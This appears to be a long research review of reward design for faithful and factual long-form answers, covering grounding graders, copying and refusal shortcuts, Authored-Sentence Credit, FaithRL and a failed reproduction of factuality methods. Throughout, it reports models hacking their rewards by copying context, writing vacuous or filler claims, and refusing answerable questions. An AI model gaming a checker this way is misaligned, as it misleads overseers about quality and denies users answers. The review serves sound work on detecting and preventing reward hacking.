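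A 2025 experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much a policy can gain from a grader. They trained two small models, partly on 2,000 web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens, each paired with a question. On these texts, the main part of the reward was 1 if GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, found support for every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise. Answers lost a little reward for faulty formatting or thin content. Replacing the all-or-nothing part with the share of supported claims made little difference. After training, the share of fully faithful answers that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gave to FACTS Grounding questions rose from 47.1% to 79.4%.

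The choice of grader seems to have mattered. Early runs with a Gemini Flash model as the grader gave worse results than runs with GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers describe as stricter. This fits the FACTS figures, where the stricter GPT-5 separated good answers from bad ones better than Gemini 2.5 Flash did. But the policy was much smaller than its grader, so the experiment can't show whether a leading model would learn as much from a grader of equal ability.

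GPT-OSS-120B also graded the final test, so the policy may only have learned to produce answers that this grader accepts. *From Refuse to Richness*, by much the same team, trained the same Qwen3 model with an all-or-nothing grounding reward and had two graders score the results separately. The share of fully faithful answers rose from 41.7% to 77.0% according to GPT-OSS-120B, and from 45.7% to 85.5% according to Gemini 3 Flash. The gain is therefore not specific to one grader, though both could miss the same errors.

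A second grader is worth the expense, because two graders can disagree even about whether training helped. When the same researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on rubric scores alone, the share of its answers that Gemini 3 Flash graded as faithful fell from 39.8% to 19.3%, while the share that GPT-OSS-120B graded as faithful rose from 33.6% to 38.5%.

With the all-or-nothing reward, both graders found that the average number of factual sentences in the Qwen3 model's answers fell by half, from more than nine to 4.6. The model may therefore have become more faithful partly by saying less, though neither grader's figures show how it achieved the gain.

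## How models raise a faithfulness score by copying, saying little or refusing

The Qwen3 model that halved its number of factual sentences under a grounding reward followed a pattern known since at least 2023. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), Roit, Ferret and colleagues trained a summarizer with an entailment model as its reward. The summaries became more consistent with their articles, but also shorter and less detailed. Later studies of longer answers found models raising the same kind of score in more harmful ways.

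### Safer summaries with fewer details

Roit and colleagues started from an 11-billion-parameter model trained to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. An entailment model estimated the probability that the article entailed the summary, and the reward was the logarithm of that probability. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the starting model. With the weaker of two penalty strengths, the share of summaries that the entailment model accepted rose from 63.9% to 94.7%, while the average length fell from about 22 words to 18.

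To see what the policy had learned, the researchers examined 60 cases from a run with the stronger penalty in which the verdict on a summary changed during training. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. For example, one summary first reported two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" and later mentioned only the arrests. In 13 cases, the policy had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

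Human raters judged 56.6% of the new summaries fully supported, up from 27.3%, and they found the important information in 78.0%, up from 61.6%. A one-sentence summary has room for only a few facts, so leaving out a doubtful one does little harm. The policy also barely increased its copying of long stretches of text. But when the researchers trained a model with only 220 million parameters, its summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries.

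The raters were also much stricter than the entailment model, which had accepted 94.7% of the summaries. Most of the errors they found were small additions, such as a job title that the article didn't give. The entailment model had accepted most of these, so training on its verdicts could not remove them.

### Why copying raises the score

*Copying Is Not Grounding*, from October 2026, studies answers of several sentences written from retrieved passages. The reward R is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, accepts as supported. The paper sorts the sentences into types:

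- A sentence is copied if at least half of its words lie in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages.
- Any other sentence is authored, meaning that the model put it into its own words.
- A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given only the question instead of the passages. "The song was released" is vacuous as an answer to a question about a song.

Models can lower their risk of being unfaithful by copying from the context. In answers sampled from four models before any training, the checker rejected sentences the models wrote themselves 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. Part of that gap could come from the checker's bias toward familiar wording. But human labels on 131,087 sentences from RAGTruth also show a gap, with errors in 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves and 1.9% of copied ones.

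The effect on the reward follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a authored. Let s_c and s_a be the shares of each kind that the checker accepts, and let ρ = n_c/n be the share of sentences that are copied. Then

R = (n_c s_c + n_a s_a)/n = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, the average reward rises linearly with ρ, the share of sentences copied. For example, if 80% of authored sentences and 95% of copied ones pass, a model that copies 40% of its sentences gets an average reward of 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. Copying 70% raises the average to 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable. GRPO can magnify this small gap of 0.045 when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

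### What the models learned

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, to raise this reward. They tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers but also have known short answers. In the table, "copy share" is the percentage of words in copied runs, "vacuous" is the percentage of supported authored sentences that are vacuous, and "exact match" is the percentage of the known short answers that appear in the model's answer.

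| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words | Vacuous | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

Under plain GRPO, the reward nearly reached its maximum while the answers became much less useful. The copy share nearly doubled, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and four in five answers no longer contained any authored sentences. This reward covered every sentence of a long answer, unlike the short-answer reward that led Si and colleagues' models to copy fragments.

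Copying alone explains only part of the rise. Before training, the checker accepted about 96% of the sentences that this model copied on ASQA, so an answer made only of such sentences would have scored about 0.96. The trained model reached 0.989, presumably by choosing short sentences that the checker was especially likely to accept.

Llama 3.1 8B instead copied almost nothing and wrote answers averaging under eight words, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." These answers earned a reward of 99.8 but an exact match of only 0.5%. CORE's developers had trained models to write such trivia on purpose, whereas Llama learned to write it from the reward alone.

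The table's last row shows that the problem isn't specific to GRPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on ready-made pairs of better and worse answers. When the researchers ranked the answers in each pair by R, the model learned to copy more. The effect was weaker but remained when they used only pairs whose answers were copied to almost the same extent.

### Penalties that moved the problem

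A KL penalty is the usual way to prevent this sort of drift. With GRPO's standard coefficient of 0.04, the penalty held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative.

A stronger penalty might seem to be the answer, but the researchers argue that no coefficient would remove the shortcuts. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

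π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and β is the coefficient. Take the earlier gap of 0.045 between an answer that copies more and one that copies less. With β at 0.04, the formula multiplies the odds in favour of the first answer by exp(0.045/0.04), or about 3.1. With β at 0.4, it multiplies them by only 1.12. But the stronger penalty would weaken the preference for an honest improvement of 0.045 by just as much, because the formula depends only on the size of the reward. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the researchers trained models only with coefficients of 0 and 0.04, so it remains possible that some value between them and the extreme gives an acceptable compromise.

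The copy penalty subtracts λ times the copy share from the reward, in addition to the KL penalty. For Qwen3.5-9B, λ was 0.071, the gap between s_c and s_a on the training questions, so that copying should no longer raise the reward on average. The copy share fell to 11.8%, but the model now refused 64.5% of the questions.

A refusal such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question" is short, copies nothing and asserts almost nothing. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were refusals, yet the average reward reached 92.0, so the checker must have accepted most of them. Across the four models and all the test sets, a grader found that 47% of the refusals from models trained with the copy penalty were wrong, because the passages answered the question at least in part. In one case, a user asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California, and the passage said that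 the state does not tax winnings from its own lottery. Two of the trained models, one with each penalty, replied that the passage did not contain the answer.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

The paper attributes part of the problem to GRPO, which gives a whole answer one advantage. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied from the context, and a second has two supported sentences that aren't copied and one unsupported sentence. The first gets a reward of 1 and the second 2/3, so GRPO reinforces the copied sentence and makes the second answer's two supported sentences less likely. The model could also have raised the second answer's reward to 1 by omitting the unsupported sentence.

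In the samples from untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, compared with 75.5% of the supported, non-vacuous authored sentences. The update therefore hardly distinguishes between the two. It would even have reinforced 58.8% of the vacuous sentences whose probability it changed.

The researchers' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores every sentence separately:

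1. Sample eight answers to a question and split them into sentences.
2. Give a sentence no credit if it is copied.
3. Give it no credit if it is vacuous, which the checker decides by reading the question without the passages.
4. Run the checker on each remaining sentence with the passages. If it gives a probability p of support above 0.5, the credit is 1 − ln p/ln 0.5. Otherwise the credit is 0.
5. Put all the sentences from all eight answers into one pool. Subtract the pool's mean credit from each sentence's credit and divide by the standard deviation.
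6. Apply the result as the advantage for every token of that sentence. The rest of GRPO stays the same, including the KL penalty.

The formula in step 4 gives a sentence a credit of 0 when the checker's probability is 0.5, 0.26 when it is 0.6, 0.85 when it is 0.9 and 1 when it is 1. A sentence that barely passes therefore earns much less than one with a probability near 1.

The museum notice from earlier gives the opening hours and ends, "Children under twelve enter free." A visitor asks whether to bring a ten-year-old on Sunday, and the model writes two answers. Suppose the checker gives the two good authored sentences a probability of 0.9.

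| Answer | Sentence | Failed test | Credit | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On Sunday, the doors open at ten. | None | 0.85 | +1 | +1.22 |
| 1 | Children under twelve enter free. | Copying | 0 | +1 | −0.82 |
| 1 | There is a museum. | Vacuity | 0 | +1 | −0.82 |
| 2 | Your ten-year-old pays nothing. | None | 0.85 | −1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | Adults pay eight euros. | Support | 0 | −1 | −0.82 |

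GRPO reinforces all three sentences in the first answer because the notice supports them, and it discourages every sentence in the second. ASC reinforces the one useful sentence in each answer that the model wrote itself.

A sentence that fails any test always ranks last, because it gets a credit of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Step 5 keeps this order, since it applies the same subtraction and division to every sentence in the pool. If at least one sentence has earned credit, the mean is above 0, so every failing sentence gets a negative advantage. If none has, all the advantages are 0 and the question affects the policy only through the KL penalty.

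The guarantee covers only failing sentences. A supported authored sentence can also get a negative advantage if its credit is below the pool's average, which may happen when the checker is only moderately confident. The checker in this study has the usual bias against paraphrase. It accepted 91% of the authored sentences closest to a passage's wording and 75% of those furthest from it. ASC therefore removes the reward for outright copying but still somewhat favors staying close to the source's words.

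### Results in twenty settings

The researchers trained four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3.5 family and two from Llama 3. The training questions came from ASQA and RAGTruth. Each model was tested on five datasets, three of which were not used in training, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Google's Gemma-4-31B, which had no part in the training, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence.

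In all 20 settings, ASC lowered the share of authored sentences that Gemma rejected and raised the number of supported authored sentences per answer. At the median, the error rate fell by 38% and the number of supported sentences rose by 46%. The table gives averages over the five datasets for Qwen3.5-9B. "Sentence reward" is a simpler version of ASC. It also compares sentences across answers, but it does not test for copying or vacuity and gives every accepted sentence the same credit.

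| Training | Authored sentences rejected | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate here, but its model refuses four questions in five and so has few chances to make an error. The paper therefore excludes a method from the error-rate comparison in any setting where it took a shortcut, defined as a rise of more than 3 percentage points in copying, vacuous sentences or refusals, or a drop of more than 15% in answer length. Under this rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 settings.

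That count depends on the margin. If a rise of up to 10 points is allowed before a method counts as a shortcut, ASC has the lowest error rate in only eight settings. The sentence reward had a lower average error rate than ASC on three of the four models, though it led to more copying in every setting. The better argument for ASC is that it reduced errors while the models wrote more sentences of their own. It also never counted as a shortcut at any margin the researchers used.

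Removing parts of the method from the Qwen3.5-9B runs shows what each part does. Without the copying test, the copy share rose from 22% to 33%, above its level before training. Without the vacuity test, vacuous sentences rose from 13% to 19% of the supported authored ones, and the error rate on ExpertQA, one of the unseen datasets, doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%. With a single advantage for the whole answer in place of ASC's credits, the model wrote slightly more supported sentences but made more errors on four of the five datasets.

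The researchers counted a sentence as an error only when Gemma gave it almost no chance of being supported. Because this test is lenient, they also had people check sentences that Llama 3.1 8B wrote in answer to 250 questions from ELI5, another dataset that was not in the training. The annotators read one random authored sentence from each version's answer without knowing which version had written it. They found 24.8% of ASC's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. This is a reduction of a quarter, whereas Gemma's verdicts for the same model and dataset imply a reduction of 38%. The improvement is real, but Gemma's verdicts probably overstate it.

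ASC did not make whole answers worse. Two graders from different companies rated its answers about equal to those of the untrained models, with ASC winning 51.0% of comparisons for one grader and 49.1% for the other. Both graders preferred the untrained models to each of the other three methods. Human annotators compared 75 pairs of answers and preferred ASC's in 22, preferred the untrained model's in 12, and called the rest ties.

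### What the tests miss

ASC's copying test compares strings of words, so a model could copy a sentence, change every fifth word and have it counted as authored. The researchers looked for this and did not find it. After training, 9.2% of ASC's authored sentences fell just below the copying threshold, compared with 11.3% before, and close paraphrases became rarer in 17 of the 20 settings. However, training lasted only 922 steps, and a longer run would give a model more time to learn to evade the test.

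The fall in refusals is partly a flaw. A grader found that 85% of the untrained models' refusals were correct because the passages lacked the answer. ASC answered most of those questions, and its answers won only 32% of the grader's comparisons with the original refusals. The method's design discourages correct refusals because they usually count as vacuous or unsupported under the checker's standards and so earn no credit. The researchers suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals.

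The vacuity and support tests use the same checker, so ASC misses the errors that the checker misses. If the checker tends to accept dropped hedges or invented causal links, a sentence with such an error can earn full credit as the model's own work. The experiment tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so it does not show what would happen with larger ones. Each competing method also had only one training run per model.

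### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* that models should copy more, because each paraphrase can distort the source and a copied passage is its own evidence. They compared six models' answers to 839 RAGTruth questions and found that the models that copied more tended to hallucinate less. This is a correlation among six models, but the human labels in *Copying Is Not Grounding* fit the same pattern.

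Long and colleagues tried three prompts that make a model copy. The first has it select relevant sentences and put them in order, and the second also allows short linking phrases. The third has one model write an answer and another review it for copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency, until enough of the answer is copied. With the small model Mistral-7B, the average score from two checkers rose from 78 with an ordinary prompt to 88 with the first method and 87 with the third. By an automatic measure, the first method's answers were much less fluent than the ordinary ones, while the third's were slightly more fluent. Because checkers give copied text higher scores, these results are weak evidence that the answers were that much more faithful.

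The researchers then used such answers to train models with DPO, starting from only 365 questions. On FaithEval's questions about passages that contradict common knowledge, their version of Llama 3 8B chose the passage's answer 92.8% of the time. The best earlier method reached 80.2%, and CANOE reached 71.4%.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but the other methods had trained on different datasets. ConFiQA is a better test of the method because none of the 365 questions came from it. On its three sets of questions, the model chose the passage's answer 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for CANOE. The lead is still large, but the training also attached the correct short answer to the preferred text and wrong answers to the alternatives. The gain may therefore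 come partly from learning to trust the passage's answer, with or without copying. The test also measures short answers, so it doesn't show whether long answers improved.

Whether copying is a fault depends largely on what the reader needs. A lawyer who asks about a contract's termination terms may well prefer the clause itself to a paraphrase, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* accepts that an ordinary faithfulness reward suits such uses. A patient who asks what a leaflet means for someone with two conditions needs sentences that the leaflet doesn't contain. Copying also repeats any errors in the source, as Long and colleagues acknowledge, and a quotation can mislead if the model leaves out the source's qualifications.

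The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Long and colleagues chose their training answers for relevance and fluency as well as copying, so a bare 14-word extract was unlikely to be selected. Plain GRPO on a faithfulness score has no such filter, and it led the model to copy whether or not the quotation answered the question. The loss of short correct answers on ASQA is a better sign of the damage than the copy share.

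### Rewards on reasoning steps

Similar shortcuts appear when developers reward the faithfulness of a model's reasoning rather than its answer. These are different targets, since the reasoning can misstate a passage even when the answer is right.

In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had people label the individual reasoning steps of ten models. When the reasoning contained at least one unfaithful step, it still led to the correct answer 49.5% of the time. The researchers chose cases on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but it shows why rewarding correct answers can reinforce unfaithful reasoning.

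They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO, first with a reward for the answer alone and then with an added reward for faithful steps. The table gives the average share of steps that one of their two graders judged faithful.

| Model size | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7% | 63.6% | 74.6% |
| 4 billion | 77.3% | 77.7% | 78.7% |
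| 8 billion | 78.3% | 76.1% | 79.1% |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest model improved at its tasks, but its reasoning became less faithful. Faithfulness fell less in the largest model and rose slightly in the middle one. The second grader's scores showed the same pattern. Adding the step reward improved both the reasoning and the answers at every size.

CRAFT's rules made reasoning more faithful without scoring it, which seems to contradict this. But they also rewarded the model for naming the right passages, so its reward did not depend on the answer alone. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in models trained to search using answer rewards. On HotpotQA, a grader judged that one such model, Search-R1, properly used the text it had just retrieved in only 56% of cases. Adding rewards for faithful intermediate steps raised the corresponding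 score by around 14%.

Models can also hack a reward given for each step of their reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) developed FaithRL for models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. When the final answer is correct, a checker gives each sentence of the reasoning a reward of +1 if the context supports it and −1 if not. The models learned to write sentences that were correct but added nothing to the reasoning, much as Llama had learned to write "A film was made."

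FaithRL penalizes sentences that repeat the meaning of earlier ones. It compares each sentence with the most similar earlier sentence. If the two mean nearly the same thing, the current sentence loses 0.2 of its reward the first time this happens, 0.4 the second time, and so on until its reward reaches 0. Unlike ASC's vacuity test, this penalty applies to informative sentences that the model keeps restating but not to trivial sentences that say something new.

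FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off at the first unfaithful sentence and has the model continue again from there, so that training can compare the two continuations. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing this step lowered the average share of faithful answers from 79.8% to 67.2%, while removing the penalty lowered it only to 77.9%. The effect of removing the penalty may look small partly because a separate penalty for repeated phrases stayed in place.

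## Adding detail and relevance to the reward, and whether the gains reproduce

A model rewarded only for supported text can learn to copy the context, refuse to answer, or write vague statements such as "A film was made." One remedy is to also reward detail and relevance. The main experiments with this kind of reward concern factuality, so they check claims against web pages instead of a supplied context. Researchers at Meta reported large gains from this kind of reward, but a second team that rebuilt their method and four other methods found almost no improvement.

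### A reward with three terms

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, published in August 2025 and revised in July 2026, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before it answers factual questions. VeriScore extracts the claims from each answer and checks them against search results. If an answer makes T claims and F of them have support, its reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × preferred

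An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The first term is close to plain precision. Adding 1 to the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer has no claims, but it also favours longer answers. A single true claim earns 0.5, and nine true claims earn 0.9.

The second term rewards detail. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before.

In the third term, "preferred" is 1 if a grader rates the answer above a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B is the grader and also writes the reference answer. The grader's prompt includes an instruction not to verify any facts.

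Suppose an answer makes nine claims, six of them supported, and the grader prefers it. With λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1, the reward is 6/10 + 0.01 × ln 7 + 0.1, or about 0.72.

The relevance term addresses a problem from the team's early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on precision and detail but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

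The relevance term may be too small to prevent this. If the lecture on immigration law makes 19 claims, all true, it scores 19/20 + 0.01 × ln 20, or 0.98, even when the grader prefers the reference. The relevant answer with three errors scores only 0.72. A relevance bonus of 0.1 can change which of two similarly precise answers scores higher, but it can't offset a large difference in precision.

### What each term did

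Chen and colleagues trained the model with several versions of the reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

| Terms used | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
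| Untrained model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the first term alone, precision rose by almost 25 points, but GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims but made the answers even worse. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail term with a relevance term lowered precision by about 6 points and raised the win rate above 50%.

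The researchers chose this version, with λ = 0, as their main model, so their headline results come from training without the detail term. Answers still gained supported claims, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the first term's denominator.

Reinforcement learning also accounts for only part of the 23-point gain in precision. The team first fine-tuned the model on its own most accurate answers, which alone raised precision to 55.9%, though with fewer supported claims. Adding DPO after that raised precision to 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's, but the win rate was only 37.8%. The three-term reward's advantage over DPO is therefore more in the quality of the answers than in their accuracy.

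A separate experiment supports the finding that precision alone is a poor target. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained Qwen3-8B with the share of supported claims as its only reward. The share of unsupported claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. The paper describes two ways models exploited the reward: adding true but irrelevant facts, and replacing informative details with trivially true statements. Counting every claim that the evidence didn't contradict, rather than only those it supported, also led to less relevant answers.

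The paper's own all-or-nothing reward, which penalizes only contradictions, did better on both measures. Unsupported claims fell to 37.5%, and the AlpacaEval score hardly changed, at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model can't raise this reward by adding irrelevant true claims, but it can by saying less, and with a weak KL penalty it learned to write very short answers.

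### The cost of checking every claim

The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer because it processes sentences and claims one after another. Chen and colleagues ran these steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds. They trained on about 4,000 questions, with four answers each. Scoring those 16,000 answers one at a time would have taken 22 days with the original program and less than a day with the parallel version.

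The faster version needs a lot of hardware. It used 32 H100 GPUs to run eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which extracted and verified the claims. Training the policy, which has only 8 billion parameters, and generating its answers took another 40, so more than two-fifths of the GPUs were used only to compute part of the reward.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that checking the whole answer in one step gives two to four times the throughput of checking it claim by claim. It also collects web pages for each question before training starts, so training needs no live search.

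Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, move all of the searching to before training:

1. The untrained model answers each question eight times.
2. A small model extracts the claims from those answers.
3. A verifier checks the claims against Wikipedia.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and unimportant items, become a checklist for the question.
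5. The supported and refuted claims together train a small model to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

During training, the policy earns reward for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for making claims that the small model labels as true. Unlike a precision score, the checklist rewards the policy for including relevant facts. In Li and colleagues' comparisons, training on FActScore precision consistently made answers less complete.

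Chen and colleagues did no human checking, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They acknowledge that training against VeriScore may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks. They used different models for the training reward and the final evaluation, which reduces this risk. But both followed the same VeriScore procedure, so an irrelevant claim that earned reward in training also raised precision in the test. At $4 each, checking 183 biographies from both the trained and the untrained model would have cost about $1,500, which seems affordable for a project that ran on 72 H100s.

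### Five methods rebuilt

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five training methods, including FactGRPO, their name for Chen and colleagues' method. They first rebuilt each method as its own paper describes it, and none reproduced in full.

FLAME, which applies DPO to pairs ranked by factual precision, did improve biographies. Its developers had also claimed that this did not reduce helpfulness, reporting a win rate of 51.2% against ordinary training. The rebuilt model's win rate was only 37.7%, though the team had to use substitutes for reward models that the developers had not released.

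FactAlign learns from labels on whole answers and on single sentences. The developers' released model gained 2.7 points of F1 over its starting model, while the team's own reproduction lost 2.6 points. The reproduction left out the general-purpose data that was part of the original training mix.

KnowRL's reward for short answers is +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. If a model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so refusing pays better whenever p is below two-thirds. On 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the released model refused 93% of the time, and its correct answers fell from nine before training to two after. Its accuracy still rose as published, from 2.0% to 5.7%, because accuracy is calculated only over the questions the model answers.

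FAITH adds to the prompt whether the model probably knows the answer, and rewards the model accordingly. In a reproduction, the gains from training appeared on two of four datasets and averaged 0.3 points, compared with the published 1.2. The answers in FAITH's training data are a few words long, and the trained model's biographies shrank from 274 words to three.

The team then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on the same questions. The table shows VeriScore precision for biographies and for Alpaca-Fact, a set of factual requests. In the "relevant only" columns, claims that a language model judged irrelevant to the request get no credit.

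| Method | Biographies | Relevant only | Alpaca-Fact | Relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 35.1% | 28.3% | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 29.4% | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 28.4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 30.1% | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 37.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |

No method was substantially better than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but its answers there averaged only 0.6 claims. FactGRPO had one statistically significant gain, in F1 on biographies after the relevance filter, which rose from 0.325 to 0.342. That gain was significant when 20 supported claims counted as a complete answer, but not when the number was 23.

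### True claims that don't answer the question

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that are supported but irrelevant. Removing the credit for filler lowers precision for every method that writes long answers, by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact.

Their FactGRPO runs produced answers similar to the one about Leon Wildes. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained without the relevance term said it had no information about Suarez and described what garden designers do. The precision term of its reward was 0.93. A request about Rangi Te Kanawa produced facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa, which scored 0.67. Answers with more filler claims earned higher rewards on average, both in this run and in a second one that included the relevance term.

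The researchers conclude that the model can hack the reward with filler. The examples leave little doubt about that, but they don't show that it learned to do so in training. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that answer at length; the highest was 46%. The relevance filter also reduced precision on biographies more for the untrained model than for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO lost 15 points and the untrained model lost 13. Such a short training run shows little about how strongly the reward pushes a model towards filler. Chen and colleagues' falling win rates are better evidence of that.

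VeriScore has related weaknesses that a policy could exploit. It counted a singer's song titles as supported claims. It also extracted two versions of "was a community leader" from another biography, differing only in grammar, and gave credit for both.

### How much the measurements themselves vary

The same answer can get different scores on different runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

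The choice of evidence matters more. The team rechecked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for the methods with long answers, and the Wikipedia articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. A biography can contain many true facts that its subject's Wikipedia article omits. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO moving from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

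Recall depends on an arbitrary target number of claims, K. VeriScore calculates recall as SAFE does, but sets K to the median number of claims across the models being compared. Adding a verbose model raises K, which lowers the other models' recall. The untrained model's biographies had an F1 of 0.44 with K at 5 and 0.33 with K at 29.

To see how often VeriScore is right, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. In 78% of cases they agreed on whether the web evidence supported the claim (a kappa of 0.50). Both thought that 24 of the 300 were not claims. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

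Such errors make models look less accurate than they are. VeriScore accepted 35% of the untrained model's biography claims. If 97% of those acceptances and 65% of the rejections were right, about 57% of the claims would have support. This correction is rough, because the audit leaves out claims on which the annotators disagreed and covers other requests as well. But it suggests that a reward based on VeriScore often penalizes claims that the evidence supports.

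The relevance filter makes a similar mistake. The annotators confirmed 99% of the claims it kept and 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are probably too large.

### Does the failed reproduction refute the original?

Amatya and colleagues' FactGRPO results are weak evidence about what the full method can do, as they acknowledge. They trained for 400 steps instead of about 3,700, and updated only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, instead of the whole model. The average reward was 0.704 in the first 80 steps and 0.718 in the last 80, so the policy had hardly begun to learn. In the run without the relevance term, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The rerun therefore achieved very roughly a tenth of the effect with about a tenth of the training.

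The short run doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. In the original study, fine-tuning before reinforcement learning had already raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the fine-tuning data that Meta released, and precision went from 35.1% to 35.3%. Differences in the test biographies and training set-ups may account for some of this gap. But the missing 10-point gain is harder to dismiss than the failure of the shortened run, because both teams used the same data at this stage.

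A third team had mixed results with the same reward. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained five models with all three terms as a baseline for their own method. Llama 3.1 8B's precision stayed at about 63%, while its recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. F1 fell slightly for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and rose by less than two points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Luo and colleagues don't report the weights λ and μ or the length of training, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully. A large λ could explain why Llama's answers became more detailed but no more precise.

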